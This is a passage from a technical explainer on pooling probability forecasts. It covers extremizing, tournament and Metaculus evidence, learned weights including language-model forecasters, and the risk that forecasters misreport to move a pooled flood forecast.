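| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

A little algebra shows how many questions it takes to detect gaps of this size. Suppose one pool gives the correct probability p and the other misses it by d. Using the halved Brier score, the second pool does worse by d² on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 2d√(p(1 − p)). For the average difference to reach two standard errors, the number of separate questions has to be about

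16p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Near even odds, it takes about 40,000 questions to distinguish two pools whose forecasts differ by one percentage point, and about 1,100 if they differ by six. Ana and Ben's pools are unusually far apart, giving probabilities of 0.37 and 0.19 for a flood, but the agent would still need about 110 such occasions to distinguish them if 0.37 were correct.

### A geopolitical tournament

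The best-known evidence for extremizing comes from a forecasting tournament backed by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. In its first year, 1,973 people on one team forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) split the forecasters on each of 80 two-option questions into halves by self-rated expertise. They then looked for the extremizing factor that gave each half the lowest Brier score across all 80 questions.

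| Forecasters | Pool | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

These corrections are large enough that a factor of 2.43 turns an average forecast of 0.70 into 0.89. The median scored better than the mean before extremizing but worse afterwards, so an agent that intends to extremize should not choose the median on the basis of a comparison of plain pools. After extremizing, the less expert half had the best score in the table.

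However, Baron and colleagues fitted each factor to the same questions they scored it on, so the improvements are the most that any single factor could have achieved. They also left out one question as misleading. Its average forecast was on the wrong side of 0.5, so extremizing would have made that forecast worse, and leaving the question out favours a higher factor.

The factors are also less precise than they look. Baron and colleagues report an error of 0.05 for the factor of 2.43, which is how much it varied when they left out one question at a time. Leaving out one of about eighty questions barely changes the sample, so the usual conversion to a standard error multiplies this spread by about nine, giving roughly 0.45. Baron and colleagues later found best factors below one in other groups, presumably because those forecasts were too extreme to begin with.

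In unpublished data, Baron and colleagues got worse results when they extremized forecasts before taking the mean rather than after, possibly because extremizing each forecast also strengthens those on the wrong side of 0.5. With a log pool the order makes no difference, because multiplying every forecast's log-odds by the same factor multiplies their average by that factor.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, averaged the log-odds of forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, then extremized the result. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a blog post that reviews the paper, this rule had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, the log pool and a more elaborate transformation of the linear pool. The best extremizing factor was between 1.161 and 3.921. A pooled forecast of 0.70 becomes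 0.73 with the lower factor and 0.97 with the upper one, so the data supported extremizing but did not settle how much. This paper shares most of its authors with the other one, which describes it as a companion, so the two should not count as independent confirmations.

### Metaculus

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) compared the rules on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website where people can revise their forecasts while a question is open. It tested the rules once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts. In the table, the Brier scores are the halved kind and the log penalty is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better throughout.

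| Rule | Brier, equal weights | Log penalty, equal weights | Brier, recent favoured | Log penalty, recent favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.138 | 0.439 | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.418 | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Log pool | 0.130 | 0.410 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, best factor | 0.127 | 0.399 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Log pool, best factor | 0.126 | 0.391 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Log pool, theoretical factor from 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
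| Log pool, theoretical factor from 0.36 | 0.120 | 0.377 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The log pool scored better than the linear pool in every column, but favouring recent forecasts improved the linear pool's Brier score by 0.016, twice as much as switching to the log pool did. When Sevilla extremized both equally weighted pools, the gap between their Brier scores fell from 0.008 to 0.001. Much of the log pool's advantage on these questions therefore came from producing more extreme probabilities, which an agent can also get by extremizing an average.

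Sevilla fitted the best factors, between 1.50 and 1.60, to the same questions used to score them. Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived the theoretical factor without using those questions. They looked for the factor with the best worst-case guarantee, provided that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before. For large groups it approaches the square root of three, about 1.73, and on Metaculus it nearly matched the fitted factors. However, the theorem concerns estimates of quantities, and Sevilla had to assume that it carries over to log-odds. Neyman himself advised Sevilla to use data to choose the factor.

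Changing the baseline helped more than tuning the factor. The method in the last row extremizes away from 0.36 rather than 0.50, because 36 per cent of the questions resolved "yes". Pooled forecasts between 0.36 and 0.50 therefore go up instead of down. Sevilla calculated the 36 per cent from the questions being scored, which an agent could not have done before they resolved. But Sevilla found that the share had been fairly stable, so an estimate from earlier questions might have done nearly as well.

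Simon M, who wrote the script that Sevilla adapted, doubted that the gains from extremizing would last. By Simon M's figures, Metaculus forecasters were 22 per cent underconfident before 2020 but only 4 per cent afterwards, so a factor fitted to the older questions would correct for underconfidence that had largely disappeared. In a fairer test, Simon M chose the factor using the latest 100 questions and applied it to new ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremized log pool scored only marginally better than the plain log pool and the median.

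The log pool has not beaten the mean in every test. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes tests on random groups of forecasters in which the plain mean did better than the geometric mean and any power mean of the odds, a family that includes the log pool. The median's lead over the mean has been more consistent. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared the two on forecasting-tournament questions with thirty forecasts each, and the median again generally scored better.

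### When the two scores disagree

Which pool scores best can depend on the scoring rule. In an earlier run on 847 Metaculus questions, Simon M extremized the log pool by a factor of 2.5. Its Brier score improved slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but its log penalty worsened from 0.370 to 0.386. A few confident mistakes are enough to cause this. A factor of 2.5 turns a forecast of 0.95 into 0.9994. If the event then doesn't happen, extremizing has raised the Brier score only from 0.90 to nearly 1.00, but the log penalty from 3.0 to 7.4.

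Rare disasters raise the same problem for the plain pools. For example, one forecaster might put the yearly probability of a dam failure at 5 per cent and another at 0.01 per cent, and the dam might fail once in a hundred years.

| Rule | Forecast | Brier score | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.5% | 0.01013 | 0.0620 |
| Log pool | 0.23% | 0.00996 | 0.0631 |

The log pool has the better Brier score because its forecast of 0.23 per cent is closer in absolute terms to the observed 1 per cent than the linear pool's 2.5 per cent. The linear pool has the better log penalty because its forecast is two and a half times the observed figure, whereas the log pool's is less than a quarter of it.

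An agent should care about whichever error would change its actions. If the true risk is 1 per cent a year, a precaution that costs 0.5 per cent of the damage it would prevent is worth taking every year, but an agent using the log pool would never take it. A precaution that costs 2 per cent is not worth taking, but an agent using the linear pool would buy it every year. Baron and colleagues justify the Brier score by assuming that the probabilities at which people act are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That assumption fits disaster planning poorly, because most of those probabilities are close to zero.

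A hundred years of data would not settle which pool is better. With no dam failures, the log pool would have done better on both scores, and with two, the linear pool would have. One failure more or less can therefore decide the comparison. Sets of a few hundred ordinary questions contain few events that forecasters considered nearly impossible.

### Forecasts of quantities

Forecasters predicting a number, such as the height of a river or next week's hospital admissions, can describe their uncertainty with quantiles. A forecaster's 90 per cent quantile is the value they think the number has a 90 per cent chance of falling below. Quantile averaging averages the forecasters' values at each probability level, whereas the linear pool averages their probabilities at each value. Infectious-disease forecast hubs, which combine predictions from many modelling teams, have to choose between the two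 methods because their teams submit quantiles.

Quantile averaging and the linear pool can give very different results. Suppose Ana expects another river to peak at 5 metres and Ben expects 3, and each gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre. Quantile averaging produces a bell curve of the same width centred on 4 metres, a height both consider unlikely. The linear pool produces a curve with two humps, one at 3 metres and one at 5.

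| Rule | Middle 90 per cent | Chance of more than 5.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 3.2 to 4.8 metres | 0.1% |
| Linear pool | 2.4 to 5.6 metres | 8% |

The linear pool is wider because it adds the disagreement between forecasters to the uncertainty each one reports. That helps when forecasters are overconfident, since their disagreement reveals uncertainty that their individual forecasts leave out. When each forecaster is already calibrated, the extra width makes the linear pool underconfident, and quantile averaging does better.

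Seaver's second session is relevant here, although it compared the linear pool with a log pool of the forecasters' curves. For bell curves of equal width, such a log pool gives the same result as quantile averaging. Ten groups of four drew probability curves for unknown percentages. With calibrated curves, half of the true values would fall in the middle half of their curves and 2 per cent in the outermost 2 per cent.

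| Before discussion | True values in the middle half | True values in the outermost 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 28.7% | 25.1% |
| Log pool | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| Linear pool | 52.4% | 5.0% |

The individuals were badly overconfident. The log pool kept nearly all of their overconfidence, while the linear pool removed most of it. After discussion, only 34.4 per cent of the true values fell in the linear pool's middle half. The members had moved closer together without becoming much more accurate, so they no longer disagreed enough to make the pool wide enough. Even before discussion, the linear pool's overall score was barely better than a flat curve that treats every percentage as equally likely.

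Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed two older sets of interval estimates. They combined the intervals in four ways, including averaging the end points (quantile averaging) and averaging the probabilities (the linear pool). They also found that combining intervals can reduce the overconfidence of individual estimates. An agent choosing between these two methods should therefore check how often the truth has fallen inside its forecasters' own intervals. If their 90 per cent intervals have contained the truth only 60 per cent of the time, the agent should start with the linear pool.

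### Using the results

The median scored better than the plain mean in the tournament, on Metaculus and in the 2026 comparison. Extremizing improved scores in the tournament and on Metaculus when researchers chose the factor afterwards. Other findings have less evidence. The evidence for the gain from a baseline of 0.36 comes only from Metaculus, and the evidence that the multiplicative pool scores poorly comes from forty people answering trivia questions.

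Almost all of this evidence comes from yes-or-no questions, so it is a poor guide to questions with three outcomes, like Ana and Ben's. For those, the log pool's result depends on how the agent divides the events. Most of the groups were also larger than two, and the median loses its advantage with only two forecasters.

The agent can still borrow a factor for the flood forecast, but it should check how much its decision depends on that factor. If it starts from the log pool's 0.186 and extremizes away from the record of one flood in ten seasons, a factor of 1.50 gives 0.248 and the agent does nothing, while 1.55 gives 0.254 and it lays sandbags. Sevilla's best factors for the log pool were 1.50 with equal weights and 1.55 with more weight on recent forecasts, and no dataset is precise enough to distinguish them. If the agent extremizes away from 0.50 instead, a factor of 1.55 gives 0.09.

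To test whether a borrowed rule suits its own forecasters, the agent should fix the rule and the factor before new questions resolve, then score the rule and the plain linear and log pools on the same reports. The score should reflect the probabilities at which the agent acts. If the factor is too high, the rule will do worse than the plain pools on the new questions even though it beat them on the old ones, and most of the loss will come from a few confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

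## Learning weights from track records, with language models as forecasters

A record of past forecasts can help the agent choose its weights as well as its pooling rule. Ana and Ben have had equal weights so far, but different weights can change the decision. In the linear pool, the agent does nothing if Ana's weight is below about 0.33, lays sandbags if it is between 0.33 and 0.83, and evacuates if it is higher. Learned weights beat equal ones when the record is long enough to show who forecasts better, but many records are too short for that.

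### Cooke's method

The best-known way to turn a record into weights is Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, which dates from the late 1980s. As *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes it, the analyst asks experts seed questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. Experts usually answer with quantiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each expert gets one score for calibration and another for informativeness, which is higher for narrower intervals. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight in a linear pool. Experts who fall below a threshold get no weight, and the user sets that threshold, according to the review *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

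The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored by chance. With 20 seed questions, about two true values should fall outside an expert's 90 per cent intervals. The score drops quickly as the number of misses rises. The table assumes that the misses are split equally between the two sides, and so are the other values.

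| True values outside the interval, of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0001 |

Informativeness usually varies much less, so a few answers can decide nearly all the weights.

Cooke's method detects some expertise. Dong and colleagues describe a test by Cooke and Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution scored better than its students on technical questions. Cooke and Goossens also compared three ways of weighting experts in 45 studies. Cooke's method came first in 27 and beat equal weights in 44. But they judged the pools by the method's own score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Dong and colleagues point out that this may have favoured the method and does not show how well it works on new questions.

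The evidence from new questions is less impressive. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated eight experts, 20 seed questions and 40 new questions. Cooke's weights reduced the error by 13 to 19 per cent compared with equal weights. A version that optimises the weights gained little or nothing, because it gave almost all the weight to one or two experts. The simulated experts' skill carried over to the new questions, which may not happen with real experts.

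*Chimeric forecasting* (2022) tested performance weights (though not Cooke's) on real forecasts of an epidemic in the United States, made by people and computer models. For cases, these weights generally did about as well as equal weights. For deaths, their effect depended on how the researchers filled in missing forecasts. With one method, the weights helped the computer models and hurt the human forecasters, and with another they did the reverse. An agent whose forecasters skip questions will also find that the results depend on how it fills the gaps.

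### What a short record can show

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

A short calculation shows why equal weights are so hard to beat. Suppose two forecasters report p and q, the first has weight w in a linear pool, and w* is the weight that would give the best average score. Using the halved Brier score,

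cost of using w = (w − w*)² × average of (p − q)²

If the best weight is 0.65 and the two forecasts typically differ by 0.2, equal weights raise the pool's expected Brier score by only 0.15² × 0.2² = 0.0009. Estimating the weight from n past questions raises it by about the pool's Brier score divided by n, because luck affects the estimate. For a pool that scores 0.16, the two increases are equal at about 178 questions, and with a shorter record the agent should expect to do better with equal weights. Each extra forecaster adds another weight to estimate, which raises the expected score by about the pool's score divided by n again.

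On the same assumptions, after n questions the agent should move a fraction n/(n + 178) of the way from equal weights to the estimated ones. This is about a fifth of the way after 50 questions.

### A pool for each scoring rule

The agent also needs to decide which score the weights should improve, and this choice suggests a pooling rule. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) imagine an agent who receives a score for its forecast and pays each forecaster their own score multiplied by their weight. They show that the forecast that guarantees the agent the largest profit, whatever the outcome, is the linear pool for the Brier score and the log pool for the log score. Many other proper scoring rules also have a matching pool.

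With Ana and Ben at equal weights, the profit is the pool's improvement on their average score.

| Score and pool | If gauge high, flood | If gauge high, no flood | If gauge low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, linear pool | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Brier score, log pool | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Log score, log pool | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Log score, linear pool | 1.13 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

A pool that matches the scoring rule improves the score by the same amount whether or not the river floods. With a pool that doesn't match, the agent can do worse than it would by picking Ana or Ben at random, as happens with the log pool on the Brier score if the river floods.

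This guarantee covers only the worst case, so the pool matched to a score may not do best on actual questions. On Metaculus, the log pool had a better Brier score than the linear pool, even though the linear pool is the one matched to that score.

### Learning from each outcome

The match has a practical use, because it makes the score a concave function of the weights. Small steps in the direction that improves the score will therefore not leave the agent stuck at weights that are only locally best. Neyman and Roughgarden use online gradient descent, which starts from some set of weights and adjusts them slightly after every outcome. With a step size of 0.1 and the linear pool, a flood would raise Ana's weight from 0.50 to about 0.58, and a low gauge would reduce it to about 0.45. Raiffa's rule, which treats a weight as the probability that one forecaster's whole view is right, would move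 it to 0.97 or 0.20. (An agent can also let forecasters set the weights by betting on their own forecasts.)

Regret is how far the agent's total score falls short of what the best fixed weights, known only in hindsight, would have earned. A pool with those weights may score better than every individual forecaster. For a bounded score such as Brier, Neyman and Roughgarden prove that regret after T questions is at most a constant times √T, so the average regret per question shrinks towards zero. They assume nothing about the forecasters' honesty or skill.

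But the guarantee is weak over any period that matters to a flood agent. For two forecasters and the full Brier score, the bound is about 8.5√T after T questions. That is 0.85 per question after 100 questions, and it falls to 0.01 only after about 720,000. The method may learn much faster in practice than the bound guarantees.

Learning weights is harder under the log score because its penalties have no upper limit. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give an example with two forecasters. Whichever forecaster has at least half the weight assigns a probability near zero to the actual outcome, so the log pool incurs at least half of that forecaster's enormous penalty. The other forecaster is perfect from then on, so the agent can never make up the loss.

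To rule this out, they assume that every forecaster is calibrated, though the forecasts can be correlated in any way. The agent has to choose its weights before it sees the forecasts, because otherwise it could adjust the weights to produce almost any answer. Their algorithm, a form of online mirror descent, resembles gradient descent but takes smaller steps as a weight gets closer to zero. Its expected regret grows no faster than √T log T.

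The result also holds for forecasters who are only roughly calibrated, provided none understates an outcome's probability by more than a fixed factor. Hedging is therefore fairly harmless, since a forecaster who gives a certain outcome a probability of 50 per cent understates it by a factor of only two. But a forecaster who gives 0.1 per cent to outcomes that happen one time in ten understates them by a factor of a hundred, and log-pool weights learned from such a record could perform badly.

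### Pairs of weaker language models

Language models can answer thousands of questions, so they can build up the long records that human panels lack. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used such records to test whether two weaker models could match a stronger one. Their data came from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of questions about future events, with forecasts scored once the answers are known. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. In each group, they compared the model with the best Brier score against pools of every pair of the other models, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted the weights on half of the questions and scored the pools on the other half.

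| Rule | Groups where some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all pairs that did so | Share of pairs that matched or beat both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Linear, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learned weights gave a better Brier score than equal weights for 949 of the 1,121 pairs under linear pooling and for 861 under log-odds pooling. Adding more models made little difference to the number of successful groups, which with learned linear weights was 11 for pairs, 12 for sets of three, and 11 for sets of four and five.

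The wins in the 11 groups are less impressive than they sound, because Peng and colleagues used the test data to pick both the strongest model and the winning pairs. A group of 16 models can have 105 pairs of weaker ones, and the best of 105 will usually owe part of its score to luck. A good pair existed in each of the 11 groups, but an agent would have had to find it in advance. The 28.1 per cent is a better guide to what an agent could expect from a pair chosen without looking at the test scores. Some wins are also tiny. In one group, the best log-odds pair scored 0.131 and the strongest model 0.132, each with a margin of error of about 0.01.

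The split between training and test data may also have helped the learned weights. Some questions came in related parts, such as whether it will rain in two cities and whether it will rain only in the first. Peng and colleagues kept such parts together when they analysed politics and finance separately, but in the main experiment one part could be in the training data and another in the test data.

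Their learned weights also recalibrate the forecasts they combine, because the weights need not sum to one. In one group, the best linear pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.53 and GPT-4o a weight of 0.13, so if both models forecast 0.60, the pool's forecast would be 0.40. In the five groups with the clearest gains, the weights of the best linear pair summed to between 0.66 and 0.79, so the pool lowered every probability by a fifth to a third.

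The log-odds version cannot make this correction. When both models forecast 0.50, it returns 0.50 whatever the weights are. Much of the gap between 28.1 and 7.5 per cent may therefore come from the linear pool's ability to lower all its forecasts, so the study is poor evidence that averaging probabilities is better than averaging log-odds.

Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the gains by recalibrating each weaker model separately. The best of these matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Pooling therefore seems to add something, although the pairs had far more chances than the single models to produce a good result by luck.

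### Fifteen models without a search engine

A similar question applies to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026). Douven asked 15 language models yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the internet. He trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 160 older questions to combine the models' answers, then tested both methods on 94 questions that had resolved after every language model's training data ended.

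| Method | Brier score (halved) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answer 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log pool with equal weights did worse than the median. Douven concludes that the learned methods benefit from diversity. The regression gave larger weights, positive or negative, to models whose errors were less like the others' (correlation 0.48), and the size of a model's weight was almost uncorrelated with the model's accuracy (−0.08).

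But the equal-weight pools did worse than always forecasting 0.50, which means that the models were badly overconfident. Any method that pulled their forecasts towards 0.50 would have improved the score a good deal. Douven also found a simple formula that used only two models, scored 0.243, and can never return a probability below 0.27 or above 0.73. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them, as one would expect if it mainly avoided confident mistakes. Both explanations may be partly right, and comparing the regression with a recalibrated average would help to separate them.

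Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the pool's probability fell when one of those models raised its own. Negative weights may be statistically sound, but it would be hard to defend giving one to Ben's forecast if he asked why.

Douven's study also shows that a model's record can be misleading, because the model may have seen the answers to older questions during training. On the full set of questions, a pool of small models that run on a local computer had a Brier score 36 per cent higher (worse) than a pool of large commercial models. On the 94 clean questions, the gap was 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth, and LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Weights fitted to the older questions would therefore have partly reflected memory of the answers.

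### Ten copies of one model

Accuracy alone is a poor basis for weights, because a pool also needs forecasters who make different mistakes. With equal weights and the squared error on a single event,

error of the average = average error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

This is also why the linear pool's improvement on the Brier score does not depend on the outcome. If all the forecasts are the same, the last term is zero and pooling does not improve the score.

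In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic, a forecasting company, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among five models that could use evidence from a search. On 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, the best combination was two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

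Grok 4 ranked third when the models forecast alone, but removing it from the team lowered the score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always forecasting 50 per cent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, and they consider the order of the models more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

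*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also concludes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. Suppose an agent's model has an error variance of 1. Averaging its forecasts with those of an equally good model reduces the variance only to 0.95 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging them instead with the forecasts of a model that has an error variance of 1.5 but uncorrelated errors reduces it to about 0.63.

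*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of different language models. If k equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent forecasters. At 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 (the paper gives 1.3), ten are worth 1.26, and no number of them is worth more than 1.3. Some of this correlation probably comes from surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen, so it may overstate how many mistakes the models share. Repeated answers from a single model should be even closer to one forecaster.

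Copies of one forecast can be mistaken for agreement among independent forecasters. If the agent treated ten copies that all say 0.70 as independent and multiplied them, it would get a probability above 0.999. Copies can also outweigh all the other forecasts in an ordinary average. Suppose Ben gets his 0.02 from a language model, and the agent consults the same model again under other names. With Ana's forecast and two forecasts of 0.02 from the model, the linear pool gives a flood probability of 0.253, and the agent lays sandbags. Adding a third forecast from the model lowers the probability to 0.195, and the agent does nothing, even though nobody has learned anything new about the river.

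The simplest remedy is to give each source one weight and divide it among the copies. For models that are similar but not identical, the agent can set weights using the correlation between their errors. If Ana is as accurate as each of ten models, her errors are unrelated to theirs, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.77 with one another, she should get a weight of about 0.44, compared with 0.09 under equal weights.

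### Models against expert forecasters

How much weight a model should have beside a human expert depends on the questions and on which human forecasts it is compared with. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news and forecast independently. A supervisor agent then looks into their disagreements, and a final step makes the forecast more extreme. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system did as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It did worse than market prices on a harder set of 1,610 questions from active prediction markets.

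Other comparisons show a larger human advantage. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that a human forecasting community did much better than the best single model. Douven's models, which could not search, had about twice the Brier score of the Manifold market, even when he used the market's price from the last date covered by any model's training data.

| Comparison | AI (halved Brier score) | People (halved Brier score) |
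|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster and superforecasters | 0.108 | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster and active markets | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| Best single model and a forecasting community | 0.161 | 0.084 |
| Average of 15 models and Manifold prices | 0.266 | 0.132 |

Each row uses different questions, so results are comparable only within a row. All the models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. On this evidence, a good system with access to news can match a small panel of expert forecasters, but markets and large communities have remained more accurate.

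The less accurate forecaster should sometimes still get some weight. Alur and colleagues found that combining their system's forecast with the market price beat the market price alone. They also found it hard to improve on a plain average of the system's separate runs. When they had a language model read all the forecasts and choose one number, it did substantially worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. The system's supervisor did better because it checked the disputed facts.

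The agent also cannot assume that models always err in the same direction. Alur and colleagues found that their models hedged, for example forecasting 0.60 when 0.85 was right, whereas Douven's models were overconfident. The agent has to measure the direction of the error for the models, prompts and sources it uses.

### Competence and standing

A person's forecasting weight should reflect competence, meaning how much their forecasts improve the pool. It should not determine how much their interests count, which is a matter of standing. Ben may have a terrible record of forecasting floods and still be entitled to an equal say in how much to spend on sandbags, because it is his money and his house too. A language model may deserve most of the weight in the forecast but have no say in the group's aims.

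The agent should therefore keep two sets of weights. If a long record put Ana's forecasting weight at 0.80, the linear pool would give a flood a probability of 0.58, just short of the evacuation threshold of 0.60. Ana would not be entitled to lower that threshold to 0.55 without Ben's agreement just because his forecasting weight is low. Nor can Ben demand that the agent believe his forecast of 0.02 because he is one of its principals.

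Keeping the two apart is harder when the principals want the pool to represent them as well as to be accurate. They may prefer equal forecasting weights because they can both accept that procedure. Equal weights reduce accuracy only a little when the track record is short, but they may reduce it a good deal when the record is long, and the agent should then tell the principals how much. The principals should ideally agree on the method before anyone knows whom it will favour.

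Competence also varies by subject, which is another reason to pool the premises about the river and the banks separately.

### Setting the weights

Suppose the agent has scored Ana and Ben on 50 past questions, and the best-fitting weight for Ana is 0.80. If the agent moves a fifth of the way from equal weights toward that weight, Ana gets about 0.57. The linear pool then gives a flood a probability of 0.42, and the agent lays sandbags. If the agent had used 0.80 directly, the pooled probability would have been within two percentage points of the threshold for evacuating people, with only 50 questions to support that weight.

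The agent should test the learned weights by running an equal-weight pool alongside them on every new question. If the learned weights beat equal weights on the old questions but not on the new ones, they were fitted to chance results. The agent can check for other faults without waiting for new outcomes. It can leave out one past question at a time and see whether the weights change a lot, which would mean the record is too short. It can also add a duplicate of one forecaster, which should not change the pooled forecast. If the learned weights do not sum to one, the agent should also compare the pool with a recalibrated equal-weight pool, because the benefit may have come from the recalibration. If Ben's say over the thresholds shrinks whenever he forecasts badly, the agent has confused his skill as a forecaster with his standing to help set the thresholds.

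## Protecting the pool from strategic reports

Ana gives a flood a probability of 0.72 and knows that the agent will average her figure with Ben's. If she trusts her own forecast, she will think the average of 0.37 is too low, and she can bring it closer to 0.72 by reporting 0.95. Ben has the same reason to report less than he believes. Both can have this incentive even if they want the same thing, an accurate pooled forecast. A pool is strategyproof if no forecaster can bring its result closer to what they want by misreporting. None of the rules that the agent has applied to Ana and Ben so far is strategyproof.

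### How far one report can move the pool

The table shows the pooled probability of a flood when one forecaster exaggerates and the other is honest. Ben cuts his flood probability from 0.02 to 0.0002 and adds the difference to his probability of a high gauge without a flood.

| Reports | Linear pool | Log pool | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.37 | 0.1875 | 0.076 |
| Ben gives a flood 0.0002 | 0.36 | 0.022 | 0.0008 |
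| Ana claims a flood is certain | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |

In a linear pool, a forecaster with weight w who believes p can, by misreporting, lower the result by at most wp or raise it by at most w(1 − p). The log pool has no such limit. Ben's hundredfold cut divides the flood's share by ten before rescaling, and a larger cut would reduce it further.

Ben's exaggeration under the log pool doesn't change the agent's action, because the agent was going to do nothing anyway. Ana can make the agent lay sandbags by raising her flood probability only from 0.72 to 0.85 and shrinking the other two in proportion. If she reports a little over 0.99, it evacuates. Under the linear pool, the agent lays sandbags in every row of the table, but this partly depends on the numbers in the example. If Ana's honest flood probability were 0.48 and Ben's 0.04, the average would be 0.26, and Ben could stop the agent from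 laying sandbags by reporting zero.

A report of zero therefore works as a veto in a log pool, and claiming certainty vetoes everything else. If Ana says a flood is certain while Ben says it is impossible, the pool is undefined and the agent has no number on the evening it needs one. (A pool that returns a set of probabilities survives this, but one extreme report can stretch the set.)

The usual fix is to set a minimum probability that forecasters can report for any outcome. With a minimum of 0.01, Ben can lower the log pool's flood probability only to 0.14, and Ana can raise it only to 0.51, which is enough for sandbags but not for evacuation. On a yes-or-no question with two equally weighted forecasters, the same minimum lets each of them multiply the pooled odds by a factor between about 0.1 and 10.

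Floors also distort honest reports. A floor of 0.05 would raise Ben's honest 0.02 to 0.05, and that change is enough to make an agent that uses the log pool lay sandbags. With fifty bands of river height, a floor of 0.01 on each uses up half of every forecaster's probability. Some zeros reflect knowledge, as when Ana has read the gauge. It may be better to accept a zero only if the forecaster gives evidence for it.

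### Averaging still rewards exaggeration

A limit on influence doesn't make a pool strategyproof. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) study voters who each propose a division of a budget, which has the same mathematical form as a set of probabilities. They call the mean "easily manipulated". A voter who wants the first of two projects to get 60 per cent may ask for 100 per cent to raise a low average.

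If everyone does this, the reports reveal little about what the forecasters believe. Take the three epidemiologists from the first section, who put the chance of eradicating polio at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. If they report honestly, the average is 0.5. Suppose instead that each tries to make the average equal their own figure. The first reports 0, the third reports 1, and the second reports 0.8, which brings the average to 0.6. Nobody can now do better by changing their report. The agent still gets a plausible number, but it no longer has the three honest forecasts, so it can't score the forecasters or reweight them.

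### Medians and phantom votes

With an odd number of forecasters, the median of their probabilities for one event doesn't reward exaggeration. A forecaster whose probability is above the median can report a higher one without moving the median. They can move it only by reporting a probability below it, which moves it further from their own.

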